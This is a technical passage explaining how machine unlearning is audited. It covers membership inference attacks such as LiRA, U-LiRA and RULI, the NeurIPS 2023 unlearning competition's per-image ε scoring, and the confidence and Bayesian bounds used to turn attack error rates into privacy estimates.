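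The group used 256 shadow models for most datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small images in ten classes, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In these papers, a false positive is an unseen example that the attack mistakes for a training or forgotten one. At the same false positive rate, the group's simple loss attack, which applies one threshold to every image, identified practically none of the training examples, although its average accuracy was only a few points below LiRA's 63.8%.

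Later work supports the per-example approach. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that using a separate threshold for each example greatly improves membership inference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that many researchers still regard LiRA as the best attack on a model's outputs at extremely low false positive rates. It also finds that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of test loss to training loss. Models that fit their training data much better than new data are easier targets, so an attack's results depend on both the original model's training and the unlearning method.

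### Adapting LiRA to unlearning

Kurmanji and colleagues, who also introduced the SCRUB method, were the first to adapt LiRA to unlearning. In their version, the attacker fits one of the two bell curves to models that trained on the example and then unlearned it, rather than to models that only trained on it. The attacker must therefore know the unlearning method and run it on the shadow models. In their test on CIFAR-10, with forget sets of 200 images from one class, SCRUB with an added stopping rule resisted the attack better than the other methods. They reported curves of true and false positive rates, but no ε.

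Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the same replacement in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* and named the attack U-LiRA. Suppose it is applied to the photograph of a face in the age-estimating model. The unlearned shadow models have an average scaled score of 2.0 for the correct age group (a probability of 88%), with a standard deviation of 0.5. The retrained ones average 0.5 (62%), with a standard deviation of 1. The model under attack gives a probability of 85%, which scales to 1.73. At that score, the curve for unlearned models is 3.7 times as high as the curve for retrained ones, so U-LiRA classifies the model as unlearned.

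Following this procedure exactly would mean training, unlearning and retraining many times for each example, which *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) calls computationally infeasible in most cases. Hayes and colleagues therefore used the same models for many examples. They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and ran each unlearning method on 40 random forget sets per classifier, each with 200 images from the same class. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method, which they split equally into shadow models and targets. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, they found 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never seen it.

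All of these shadow models and all the targets had gone through unlearning, including the shadow models that never saw the image in question. This large experiment therefore made the held-out comparison, although the written algorithm fits its second curve to retrained models. By the inequality above, the experiment's results apply to the definition's ε only with a factor of two.

### How much weaker attacks miss

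Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA with the strongest group attack they could find, a simple classifier from Kurmanji and colleagues. The group attack could train on outputs of the model under attack, which favoured it in the comparison. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The group attack's accuracy fell below 55% after SCRUB and after ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many parameters towards zero. After unlearning, U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times that of the group attack, so the group attack alone would understate how much influence was left.

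The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. A low-compute group attack may therefore show which of two methods is better while giving a false idea of how good either one is.

In a smaller experiment, the group fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses, plus 300 examples of their own: random strings, invented private details and false answers. They then unlearned one of these three kinds at a time. They also fine-tuned other copies without the 300 examples, so this experiment did compare unlearning with retraining, using ten shadow models and ten targets on each side. When the forget set contained private details or false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%.

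Hayes and colleagues report accuracies, not ε, but an accuracy implies a lower bound on ε. For a given accuracy, ε is smallest when the two error rates are equal, so an accuracy of 80% implies an ε of at least log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 at δ = 0, if the measured accuracy is exact.

The random strings behaved differently. After two passes of unlearning, their scores largely overlapped with those from models that had never seen them, and the attack became much less accurate. With further unlearning, the model gave the strings abnormally low probabilities, and the attack became as strong as it had been at first. Kurmanji and colleagues saw the same effect with a group attack on an image classifier, which shows that group attacks can catch a gross failure. The attack's accuracy rose from 65% before unlearning to 78% after SCRUB, because SCRUB had made the model's error on the forgotten images suspiciously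 high. Their stopping rule, which returns to the point where the error on forgotten images matches the error on similar unseen ones, lowered the accuracy to 59%, compared with 54% for a retrained model.

Stopping unlearning at the right moment for one example does not help the others, because the model unlearns examples at different speeds. Hayes and colleagues tried to defeat their own attack, U-LiRA, by dropping each random string from unlearning once its probability fell to the level expected of an unseen string. Many of the dropped strings kept losing probability anyway, because the model learned to give a high loss to random strings in general. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

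U-LiRA can be too weak because it assumes that scores follow bell curves, and unlearning may produce scores with another shape. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the scores after unlearning have two humps, but almost the same mean and variance as the scores without the example. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while an attack that estimated the shape from the data reached nearly 80%. For one real image from their experiments, switching to that attack raised the accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.

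The strength of U-LiRA also depends on the number of shadow models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) ran it with three unlearned and three retrained shadow models to test methods that remove an entire class of images, and the attack's accuracy ranged from 68% to 98%. A variance estimated from three values is very rough, so an accuracy of 68% could come from better unlearning or from a poorly fitted attack. Two papers that both report "U-LiRA accuracy" may therefore have used attacks of very different strength.

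### Examples that are hard to forget

Even a strong attack detects little if the chosen examples barely affected the original model. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to earlier audits, which picked forgotten examples at random. A language model often handles an unseen sentence as well as one it trained on because the two are similar, so an attacker struggles to tell them apart even before any unlearning.

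Du and colleagues' version of the attack, U-LiRA+, inserts mislabelled texts into the training data. In a task that sorts film reviews by sentiment, "I love this movie so much!" might be labelled "negative". A model is unlikely to give that answer unless it was trained on the mistake. The auditor mislabels a set of texts, trains a model on a random half of them, and then applies the unlearning method to that half. For every text, the auditor also trains shadow models that unlearned it and shadow models that were never trained on it. The attack then guesses which texts the audited model unlearned and which it was never trained on. It correctly identified more than 70% of the unlearned texts at a false positive rate below 0.1%. Du and colleagues do not report ε.

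They call the earlier audits flawed, but that seems too harsh under the definition. If retrained and unlearned models behave the same way on an ordinary sentence, the true ε for that sentence is small and an attack on it should fail. The mistake is to assume that the result also holds for unusual examples. Testing a mislabelled text shows what a method can leave behind in a bad case, but little about what it leaves behind for a typical person's data.

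Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, look for difficult examples in the existing data. Their framework, RULI, first runs LiRA on ordinary models to find the "vulnerable" images, which an attacker can most easily recognise as training data. It mixes these into a forget set with images that are hard to recognise or randomly chosen, but attacks only the vulnerable ones. RULI also estimates the shape of each distribution from the shadow models' scores instead of assuming a bell curve.

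The framework runs two separate tests. The *privacy leakage* test is the held-out comparison, which checks whether a given unlearned model forgot the image or never saw it. The *efficacy* test checks whether an answer came from a model that forgot the image or from one trained without it. This is close to the retraining comparison but not identical, because in RULI's formulas the models trained without the target image may still have trained on the rest of the forget set, while the definition leaves out the whole forget set.

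The table gives the share of forgotten images that each attack identified on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1%, averaged over ten runs. Random guessing would identify 1%. Naderloui and colleagues ran their own implementation of U-LiRA and did not use it to measure efficacy.

| Unlearning method | Attack | Target images | Leakage | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | U-LiRA | Random, one class | 1.13% | – |
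| SCRUB | U-LiRA | Vulnerable | 8.6% | – |
| SCRUB | RULI | Random, one class | 1.7% | 7.0% |
| SCRUB | RULI | Vulnerable | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| ℓ1-sparse | RULI | Random, one class | 1.37% | 18.0% |
| ℓ1-sparse | RULI | Vulnerable | 1.4% | 23.3% |

Against SCRUB, the choice of images affected attack success far more than the choice of attack did. U-LiRA's success rate rose from 1.13% on random images to 8.6% on vulnerable ones, while RULI reached only 1.7% on random images.

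The two tests gave very different results for ℓ1-sparse unlearning. An attacker given an unlearned model guessed correctly only 54.4% of the time whether a vulnerable image had been unlearned or never used in training. In the efficacy test, the attacker was right 81.1% of the time. The method makes it hard to tell whether an image was in the data, but it changes the model in a way that training without the image would not. An auditor who measured only leakage would judge this good unlearning, even though the definition based on retraining may require a large ε.

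Pooled attacks did badly even on vulnerable images. Naderloui and colleagues applied SCRUB to a larger image model fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more varied pictures, and included vulnerable images in the forget set. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attack that pooled the scores of all the vulnerable images identified 1.0% of the forgotten ones, no better than chance, while RULI identified 10.9%. RULI's leakage test had a true positive rate of 54% at the same false positive rate on seven-token sequences that small language models had memorised from Wikipedia text.

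RULI also needs less computation than U-LiRA, because it uses each shadow model for several purposes. For 1,200 target images, the group estimated that RULI takes about 36 times as much computation as training a single shadow model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA.

### From a reported rate to ε

RULI reports accuracies and true positive rates, but no ε. One of its results can illustrate the conversion, which does not appear in the paper. The unlearning method GA+ trains in reverse on the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set. When it removed vulnerable and protected CIFAR-10 images together, the leakage test identified 22.75% of the forgotten vulnerable images at a false positive rate of 1%. With δ = 0, the formula gives

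$$\log\frac{0.2275}{0.01}=\log 22.75\approx 3.12 .$$

Because the leakage test is a held-out comparison, 3.12 is an estimated lower bound on the ε between models that forgot an image and unlearned models that never saw it. The lower bound on the definition's ε is half that, about 1.56. With randomly chosen images, the same test identified only 7% at the same false positive rate, and the two bounds fall to 1.95 and 0.97.

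The rates are averages over many images. If the inequality holds for every image, it also holds for these averages, provided that the images were split at random between those the model forgot and those it never saw. The calculation treats the measured rates as exact, but they come from a single run with a few hundred target images, so a false positive rate of 1% means only a handful of wrong answers. A few more wrong answers would noticeably lower the estimate.

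### Auditing without shadow models

The newest of these proposals, *SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), does not require training shadow models. It also gives a further reason to distrust failed attacks as evidence of unlearning. Many attackers learn to separate training data from unseen data and then apply this rule to forgotten data, which may resemble neither.

Their method, Statistical Membership Inference, takes the features that a single unlearned model computes for three groups: training examples that it kept, examples that it never saw, and the forget set. It treats the features of the forget set as a mixture,

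$$F_{\text{forget}}\approx(1-\rho)\,F_{\text{kept}}+\rho\,F_{\text{unseen}},$$

and finds the ρ (rho) that fits best. A value of 0 means that the forget set still looks like training data, and a value of 1 that it looks entirely unseen. The basic version matches the means and covariances of the features. A second version, SMI-M, uses a more flexible measure of the distance between distributions. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the forget set gives a range for ρ.

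One SMI-M audit took about 4 seconds in the group's test, compared with 41 minutes to train a single shadow model. On a dataset with ten classes, the estimates stabilized at about 200 forgotten examples. SMI-M estimated ρ at 90% to 94% for retrained models, 62% to 78% for models unlearned with SCRUB, and 55% to 69% for models only fine-tuned on the retain set.

Sun and colleagues also report that SMI-M outperformed LiRA and RULI. But every model in that comparison had been retrained from scratch, so the correct answer was always 100%, and a procedure that returned 100% for every model would have scored perfectly. Their theoretical argument is also weaker than they suggest. It gives an upper bound on an attacker's error that grows as the forgotten data diverge from the attacker's training data. A larger bound allows for larger errors but doesn't prove that they occur. U-LiRA and RULI avoid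 much of this mismatch anyway, because they learn from shadow models that have forgotten the example.

SMI outputs a proportion, ρ, and no formula converts ρ into ε. Because SMI compares groups, its result does not rule out a large ε for individual examples. If a model had forgotten 99 of 100 examples and the last remained fully recognisable, ρ would fall by about one percentage point, while the ε for that example could be arbitrarily large.

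## How did the NeurIPS competition turn attacks into a score?

Triantafillou and colleagues first estimated ε for unlearning on a large scale in a public competition, which ran from September to November 2023 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. In their proposal to NeurIPS (2023), a leading machine-learning conference, the organisers called it the first unlearning competition that they knew of. They hoped it would give the field the standard evaluation it lacked. The 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions.

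The organisers imagined a company with a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, where some users ask the company to delete their photographs. The model, a fairly small image-recognition network called ResNet-18, sorted faces from the CASIA-SURF dataset into ten age groups. It was 98.98% accurate on its training images and 96.43% on test images. The forget set contained about 2% of the training images, nearly all from the most common age group. The organisers never split one person's photographs between the forget and retain sets, so the retrained models had not trained on any photograph of anyone in the forget set.

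Entrants submitted code and never saw the photographs, the original model or the retrained models. The organisers also kept their attacks secret so that nobody could design a method to defeat those particular attacks. Unlearning could take at most about 20% of the time needed for retraining, and 512 runs had to finish within eight hours, an average of just under a minute each. A public leaderboard showed entrants their scores during the contest. To choose the winners, the organisers divided the data into new forget and retain sets and ran the submissions again.

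### From 1,024 models to one ε

The organisers trained 512 models on the retain set alone and ran each submitted method 512 times. To save computation, they started every unlearning run from the same original model. They then estimated a separate ε for each forgotten photograph in four steps.

1. They showed the photograph to all 1,024 models, noted the probability that each gave to the correct age group, and applied the logit scaling used in LiRA. This produced 512 scores from unlearned models and 512 from retrained ones.
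2. They tried many rules for telling the two groups of scores apart. Some rules used one threshold and others used two.
3. For each rule, they counted the errors and put the resulting FPR and FNR into the formula for ε, with δ fixed at a single value.
4. They kept the largest ε that any rule produced.

The table shows these steps for an invented photograph, with δ = 0 and only five rules. Each rule outputs "unlearned" for the scores in the first column and "retrained" for all others.

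| Scores judged "unlearned" | Unlearned models misjudged (of 512) | Retrained models misjudged (of 512) | Larger ratio | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.0 | 128 | 160 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| Above 0.5 | 64 | 256 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Above 0 | 20 | 352 | 8 | 2.08 |
| Above −1.0 | 0 | 470 | – | Discarded |
| Between 0.2 and 2.5 | 48 | 288 | 4.67 | 1.54 |

The third rule correctly identifies 160 retrained models and misclassifies 20 unlearned ones. Its ratio of 8 is the largest in the table, so the photograph's ε is log 8, or about 2.08.

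The fourth rule makes no errors on unlearned models, which would make ε infinite. The organisers discarded such rules because they suspected that, with more models, the error rate would be small but not zero. They accepted an infinite ε only when a rule made no errors of either kind. The other values are *plug-in estimates*, which treat the observed error rates as exact. Choosing the best rule on the same scores used to measure its errors also tends to make ε too large.

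### Why some rules need two thresholds

A single threshold works well when one group of models mostly scores higher than the other. But unlearned and retrained models may have similar middle scores, with the unlearned models' scores clustered more tightly.

Suppose half of a method's runs give a photograph a score between 1.9 and 2.1, while the scores from the other half are distributed exactly like those of retrained models. Only 2% of retrained models score inside that band, and the rest are split equally above and below it. The band therefore contains 51% of unlearned models. A rule that labels a model "unlearned" if it scores inside the band misclassifies 49% of unlearned models but only 2% of retrained ones, which gives an ε of log(0.51/0.02) ≈ 3.24.

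No single-threshold rule does better than answering "retrained" for every score above 2.1. That rule identifies 49% of retrained models and misjudges 24.5% of unlearned ones, which gives an ε of only log 2 ≈ 0.69. An auditor who tried only single thresholds would greatly underestimate how easy these models are to tell apart.

Triantafillou's group found such cases among the real entries. The plots of scores for individual photographs varied widely in shape, both between photographs and between methods, and in some plots one set of scores formed a narrow peak inside the broader spread of the other. Rules with three or more thresholds could capture still more complicated shapes, but the researchers decided against them because such rules might fit chance patterns in a limited number of scores.

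### From ε to points

The organisers converted each photograph's ε into points by dividing the possible values into 13 bins of width 0.5. Each bin is worth half as many points as the one before it, so an ε in bin n earns $2/2^{n}$ points.

| ε | Bin | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 5 | 0.0625 |
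| 6.0 to 6.5 | 13 | 0.00024 |

The photograph with an ε of 2.08 falls into bin 5 and scores 0.0625 points. The bins stop at 6.5 because, with 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1 in 512. The largest finite ratio is therefore 511, which gives an ε of log 511, or about 6.24. The bins are numbered from 1, as in the scoring document that the organisers of the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition published in August 2023. The formula in their 2024 paper starts at bin 0, which would double every score, although the accompanying text also numbers the bins from 1.

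The average number of points over all forgotten photographs is the *forgetting quality*, F. Since a method could forget everything by ruining the model, the organisers multiplied F by two accuracy ratios:

$$\text{final score}=F\times\frac{\text{retain accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{retain accuracy, retrained}}\times\frac{\text{test accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{test accuracy, retrained}}.$$

Suppose a method has an F of 0.10. Its unlearned models are 97% accurate on the retain set and 94% accurate on test images, compared with 99% and 96% for retrained models. The final score is 0.10 × 0.980 × 0.979 ≈ 0.096. Losing two percentage points on each measure therefore reduces the score by only about 4%, whereas moving every photograph up one bin would double it.

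The actual scores were low. The eighth-placed team, Ahn, Lee and colleagues, reported in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* an average of 0.094 for the better of their two methods and 0.046 for the organisers' baseline, which only continued training on the retain set. If every photograph had an ε of 2.08 and accuracy matched that of retraining, the score would be 0.0625. Even a leading entry was therefore far from making unlearned and retrained models indistinguishable.

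### What an average of points can hide

The organisers considered computing one ε from the pooled scores of all forgotten photographs. They rejected this because photographs differ in difficulty, the same problem that weakens group comparisons. Two methods can also have the same overall ε but treat many individual photographs very differently.

The organisers combined the photographs' ε values by sorting them into bins and awarding points according to the bin. This made the score less sensitive to noise than averaging the ε values. They considered using the largest ε, but worried that it would be too pessimistic and would not separate the entries, since many methods did equally badly on their worst photographs. They also considered quantiles, such as the ε that 90% of photographs stay below, but thought that points gave a more detailed comparison.

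The average is useful for ranking methods but is no longer a privacy guarantee. For example, method A might give every photograph an ε of 0.8, while method B gives half of them 0.2 and the other half 6.2. Method A's forgetting quality would be 0.5 and method B's would be 0.5001. If both methods were equally accurate, method B would win, even though an attacker could find very strong evidence about half of the photographs.

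*Gone but Not Forgotten* (2024) argues for worst-case measures because people who ask for deletion care mainly about the worst that could happen to them, not the average. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning supports this view, since the method's ε must be at least the largest true ε of any photograph. The method's ε may be even larger, because an attacker can combine a model's answers on several photographs.

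Halving the points also gives designers little reason to help the people with the least protection. Reducing one photograph's ε from 1.2 to 0.9 adds 0.25 points to the total. Reducing another's from 6.2 to 3.2 adds only about 0.015, though the second change cuts the limit on the attacker's evidence by a factor of 20.

### How entrants raised their scores

Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues report in *Machine Unlearning*, a set of slides about the competition, that 40% of the leaderboard beat the baseline. Most of the leading methods first damaged what the model had learned and then repaired its accuracy by training on the retain set. The winning team, Fanchuan, first pushed the model towards giving every age group the same probability on the forgotten photographs. It then alternated between making the model's outputs on forgotten and retained photographs less alike and training normally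 on the retain set. The fourth-placed entrant, Sebastian Oleszko, reset the 99% of weights closest to zero and then briefly retrained the model.

Entrants also learned that their scores depended on how much their unlearned models varied. Ahn's team reset some layers of the network before repairing it. When the team chose the layers by a standard measure of importance, it scored 0.049, slightly less than the 0.050 it measured for the baseline in the same experiment. It scored 0.062 when it chose the layers at random. The team attributed the difference to the importance measure selecting the same layers in every run, which made the 512 unlearned models too similar. The fifth-placed team divided its 512 runs between two methods, one that transposed weights in the network and one that trained on artificial labels.

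Matching the spread of retrained models is a legitimate goal, because the definition compares whole distributions. But the competition started every run from the same original model, which made added randomness more useful than it would normally be. A method with no randomness would produce 512 identical unlearned models, and an attack could pick them all out with two thresholds set close together around their common score. If each run started from a separately trained model, the scores would vary even if the method added no randomness. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) warns that results from a single trained model can be unrepresentative, particularly for deterministic methods.

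### Did the leading entries beat earlier methods?

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues retested seven of the top eight entries, leaving out the fifth-placed one because they could not reproduce it. They compared the seven with five published methods, including SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning. This time they used 1,024 models of each kind and trained a separate original model for every unlearning run. Several entries beat all the published methods on both forgetting quality and the final score. Oleszko's method had the best forgetting quality, but its score fell the most when they adjusted for accuracy.

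The comparison favoured the competition entries because their designers had spent weeks improving this score on this dataset, while researchers had designed the published methods with other measures in mind. To compensate, the group tested up to 27 combinations of settings for each published method and kept the one with the best final score, but acknowledged that the entries still had a strong advantage.

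The group also tested the methods on a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, which they made similar in size to the face dataset. They tried each method's old settings first, then tuned lightly. Some of the entries still beat the published methods, but others did not. Oleszko's method was by far the best with its old settings. The group found no good settings for the winning Fanchuan method, though more tuning might have helped. A published method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set did better than some of the leading entries. The competition's ranking therefore does not transfer reliably to other datasets.

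*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) objects more broadly to judging unlearning by scores, because designers can build methods specifically to optimise them. It proposes a formal definition based on indistinguishability instead. The competition's score starts from such a definition, but entrants could still optimise the final average.

### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

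Computing ε for every photograph requires hundreds of retrained models, so many papers instead use the *accuracy gap*, the difference between the accuracy of unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. In the competition's task, retrained models were 85.6% accurate on this set, and models from the fine-tuning baseline were 93.6% accurate. The gap of eight percentage points suggests that the baseline models still contained information about some of the forgotten photographs. The baseline also had the lowest forgetting quality, so the two measures agree here.

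For other methods, the accuracy gap and forgetting quality often give different results. Triantafillou and colleagues found several methods with similar accuracy gaps but very different forgetting quality, and concluded that the gap is a poor proxy for unlearning as they define it.

Accuracy records only whether the model ranked the correct age group first. If retrained models give that group a probability of 95% and unlearned models give it 70%, both answers are correct and the accuracy gap is zero. Yet the scaled scores are 2.94 and 0.85, and an attacker could easily tell the models apart if the scores varied little between runs. Averaging over photographs hides further differences, because an unlearned model can make as many mistakes as a retrained model but on different photographs.

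Triantafillou's team also ran the group comparison from Kurmanji and colleagues and measured how far the attack's accuracy on unlearned models differed from its accuracy on retrained ones. The leading entries again did better than the baseline, but they ranked in a different order than they had on forgetting quality. Even with 500 models of each kind, the uncertainty was too large for the team to draw firm conclusions about how the two measures relate.

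### Photographs that no method forgot

Because each photograph has its own ε, the group could also check whether different methods failed on the same photographs by adding up each one's ε across twelve methods. The largest ε they could measure for one method was about 6, so the highest possible total was about 72. A few photographs came close to that total, so all twelve methods failed on them almost completely. Others had low totals and were easy for nearly every method.

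Between these extremes, the methods' results often differed. Oleszko's method and Forget, from Ahn's team, had the highest forgetting quality but did poorly on mostly different photographs. Forget also left very few photographs with an ε above 4, unlike the other leading methods. A company worried about its least protected users might therefore prefer Forget, even though it placed eighth.

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation for the hardest cases. In experiments on standard image datasets, most methods did worse when the original model had memorised the forgotten examples, meaning that it classified them correctly only because it had trained on them. Methods also did worse when the network represented the forgotten and retained images similarly, because erasing one set then tends to damage the other.

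The explanation from Zhao's team is plausible for the competition's photographs but unconfirmed, because the team did not test them. The team also measured success by differences in accuracy, which can miss changes that an attack would find. They suggest some deletion requests may be so difficult that retraining is the only adequate response.

### Later uses of the score

The competition's score has not become the standard its organisers hoped for. *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes a later contest on unlearning in language models. That contest's final score averaged three measures, none of which is an ε for an individual example: performance on the contest's own tasks, a membership inference score, and results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

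In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) used the organisers' published scoring code to check whether they could save computation by leaving examples that had barely influenced the original model out of the forget set, without making forgetting worse. The face dataset was no longer freely available, so they applied the code to the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the winning Fanchuan method had a forgetting quality of 0.019 with the full forget set and 0.021 without the low-influence examples, a difference within the margin of error.

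These values cannot be compared with the competition's scores, because the data differ and Kleiman's team used only 20 models of each kind on CIFAR-10. With so few models, the largest finite ε is log 19, about 2.94, which corresponds to a score of 0.031 under the competition's bins. If the team kept those bins, an average of 0.019 would suggest that the attacks perfectly separated unlearned from retrained models for more than a third of the forgotten images.

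## How far can the number be trusted statistically?

The competition's values of ε are plug-in estimates from 512 models of each kind. Another 512 of each would produce different error counts and a different ε. An *audit lower bound* accounts for this variation by giving a value that the true ε exceeds with a stated confidence, usually 95%.

The difference between the plug-in estimate and the audit lower bound can change a conclusion. The attack on the age-estimating model misjudged 15 of 100 unlearned models and 40 of 100 retrained ones. These counts give a plug-in estimate of 1.39 but a 95% audit lower bound of only 0.75, so the method might still achieve ε = 1, even though the estimate alone seems to rule it out. If the error rates were the same in 1,000 models of each kind, the bound would rise to about 1.19, and the auditor could rule out ε = 1.

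### From error counts to a bound

Most auditors start with *Clopper–Pearson intervals*, a standard way to limit an unknown rate after a fixed number of trials. Suppose an attack makes x errors in N runs. The upper limit $\bar p$ is the error rate at which x or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{N}{i}\,\bar p^{\,i}(1-\bar p)^{N-i}=0.025 .$$

With no errors in 512 runs, this reduces to $(1-\bar p)^{512}=0.025$, so $\bar p$ is about 0.72%. An attack with no observed errors may therefore still be wrong as often as about once in 139 runs.

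The auditor computes such a limit for both error rates. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The limits then replace the observed rates in the formula for ε:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{LB}}=\max\left\{0,\;\log\frac{1-\delta-\overline{\mathrm{FPR}}}{\overline{\mathrm{FNR}}},\;\log\frac{1-\delta-\overline{\mathrm{FNR}}}{\overline{\mathrm{FPR}}}\right\}.$$

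This bound requires independent runs and an attack that the auditor fixed in advance. It assumes nothing about the shape of the scores.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used these intervals to audit DP-SGD, the most common way to train neural networks with differential privacy. DP-SGD limits how far any one example can move the model at each step and then adds noise. The researchers trained models repeatedly with and without a few planted examples designed to have a detectable effect on the model. Their lower bounds came within about a factor of ten of the ε proved for DP-SGD. Nasr and colleagues describe a 2021 audit that used the most revealing case available, in which the training set contains either one example or none. Its bound came close to the proven ε but required thousands of training runs.

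The organisers of the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition give both the plug-in formula and a version with confidence limits in their scoring document. They planned to use mainly the plug-in formula to save computation, but said they might compute proper bounds for the top submissions. Sarmasarkar and colleagues instead built their audit of unlearning around a test at a stated confidence, so the values they report are lower bounds.

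### How the number of models limits the result

The table shows the highest values that an experiment of a given size can produce with δ = 0. The middle column assumes one error of each kind, and the last column assumes no errors.

| Models of each kind | Largest finite plug-in ε | 95% lower bound from a perfect attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.94 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 3.28 |
| 512 | 6.24 | 4.93 |
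| 1,024 | 6.93 | 5.62 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 7.90 |

When an attack separated the competition's models perfectly, the scoring code recorded an infinite ε, but 512 models of each kind support a lower bound of only about 4.9. An auditor who sees no errors in such an experiment cannot tell whether the true ε is 6 or infinite. Jagielski's group describes the same limit. With 500 runs on each side and 99% confidence, their lower bound cannot exceed 4.54 even if the attack is perfect.

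The ceilings rise slowly with the number of models because ε is a logarithm. Raising a ceiling by one unit of ε takes about 2.7 times as many models, and a 95% bound of 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind even if the attack never failed.

Most attacks make some errors, and rare errors are hard to measure. Suppose an attack misjudges five of 512 unlearned models and half of the retrained ones. The plug-in estimate is log(0.5/0.0098) ≈ 3.9. But the true error rate on unlearned models could be almost 2.3%, more than twice the observed rate. The 95% lower bound is about 3.0, and nearly all of the drop comes from uncertainty about those five errors.

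A bound can also be zero even when the plug-in estimate looks substantial. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, compared the two values for every possible pair of error counts in experiments with up to 10,000 models of each kind. In one case, an attack rarely answers "retrained", and is right 11 times and wrong once when it does. The plug-in estimate is log 11 ≈ 2.4, but the 95% bound is zero. Training more models doesn't help if the attack still gives that answer only 12 times.

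### Bayesian intervals

The Clopper–Pearson bound is cautious partly because it puts both error rates at their upper limits at once, which is unlikely. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, consider the two rates together instead. They begin with a prior distribution for each rate that favours no particular value strongly, and update it with the observed errors. After x errors in N runs, the distribution for that rate is

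$$\mathrm{Beta}\left(x+\tfrac12,\;N-x+\tfrac12\right).$$

For any candidate ε, they then compute the probability that the two rates satisfy the inequalities of the privacy definition. Doing this for every ε gives a probability distribution for the ε that the attack implies. The values that cut off 5% at each end are the endpoints of a 90% *credible interval*.

In one example, an attack makes 25 false positives and 35 false negatives in 100 runs of each kind. The plug-in estimate of ε is 0.96. Separate intervals for the two error rates give a range for ε of 0.295 to 1.489, while the joint calculation with the same prior gives 0.522 to 1.268. The wider range is nominally a 90% interval but contains 99.8% of the probability.

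Across their experiments on image and text classifiers, the joint intervals were 34% to 40% narrower than the Clopper–Pearson ones wherever both were finite. In a simulation of an attack with 60% accuracy, estimating ε to within 0.15 with 90% confidence took about 1,500 runs with Clopper–Pearson intervals and just over 500 with the Bayesian method.

The choice of interval changes the lower bound even when an attack makes no errors. For a perfect attack over 2,000 runs, Zanella-Béguelin's group obtained lower bounds of 5.6 from two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, 5.81 from one-sided ones and 6.25 from one-sided intervals based on their prior. The data were the same each time, so two audits are comparable only if they use the same type of interval.

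Nasr and colleagues accept that the Bayesian method gives much tighter estimates but question whether the comparison is fair. A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure that is right in at least 95% of repeated audits, whereas a 95% credible interval is a range that someone who accepts the prior should be 95% sure contains the true value. Nasr and colleagues also point out that the calculation needs a numerical approximation, and that it is unclear how this affects the soundness of the bound.

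The upper end of either type of interval bounds only the ε implied by one particular attack, and a stronger attack could imply a larger ε.

### Finding a difference where none exists

Both types of interval assume that the auditor chose the attack before looking at the scores. The competition instead kept whichever threshold gave the largest ε on those scores. If unlearned and retrained models had identical distributions, the true ε would be zero, but some threshold would still appear to separate them by chance.

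Suppose four scores lie above a threshold, three from retrained models and one from an unlearned model. An attack that classifies scores above this threshold as "retrained" has a true positive rate of 3/512 and a false positive rate of 1/512, so the plug-in estimate is log 3 ≈ 1.1. Even when the distributions are identical, the four highest scores split three to one, in one direction or the other, about half of the time, and so do the four lowest. An attacker who can choose either end and either label will therefore find an ε of at least 1.1 in about three cases out of four.

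Rules with two thresholds can also pick up accidental patterns in the middle of the score range. If 1,024 scores, half from each group, are in random order, some stretch almost always has nine scores from one group and one from the other. Thresholds placed around that stretch give a plug-in estimate of log 9 ≈ 2.2. The competition tried only a selection of thresholds, which made such accidents less likely.

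These accidents lower the competition's scores. A photograph with an ε of 1.1 earned 0.25 points instead of the full point, so even an exact unlearning method was unlikely to get a perfect forgetting quality. Averaging over hundreds of photographs doesn't solve the problem, because it only cancels errors that go in both directions, and the search for the best threshold pushes every photograph's ε upwards.

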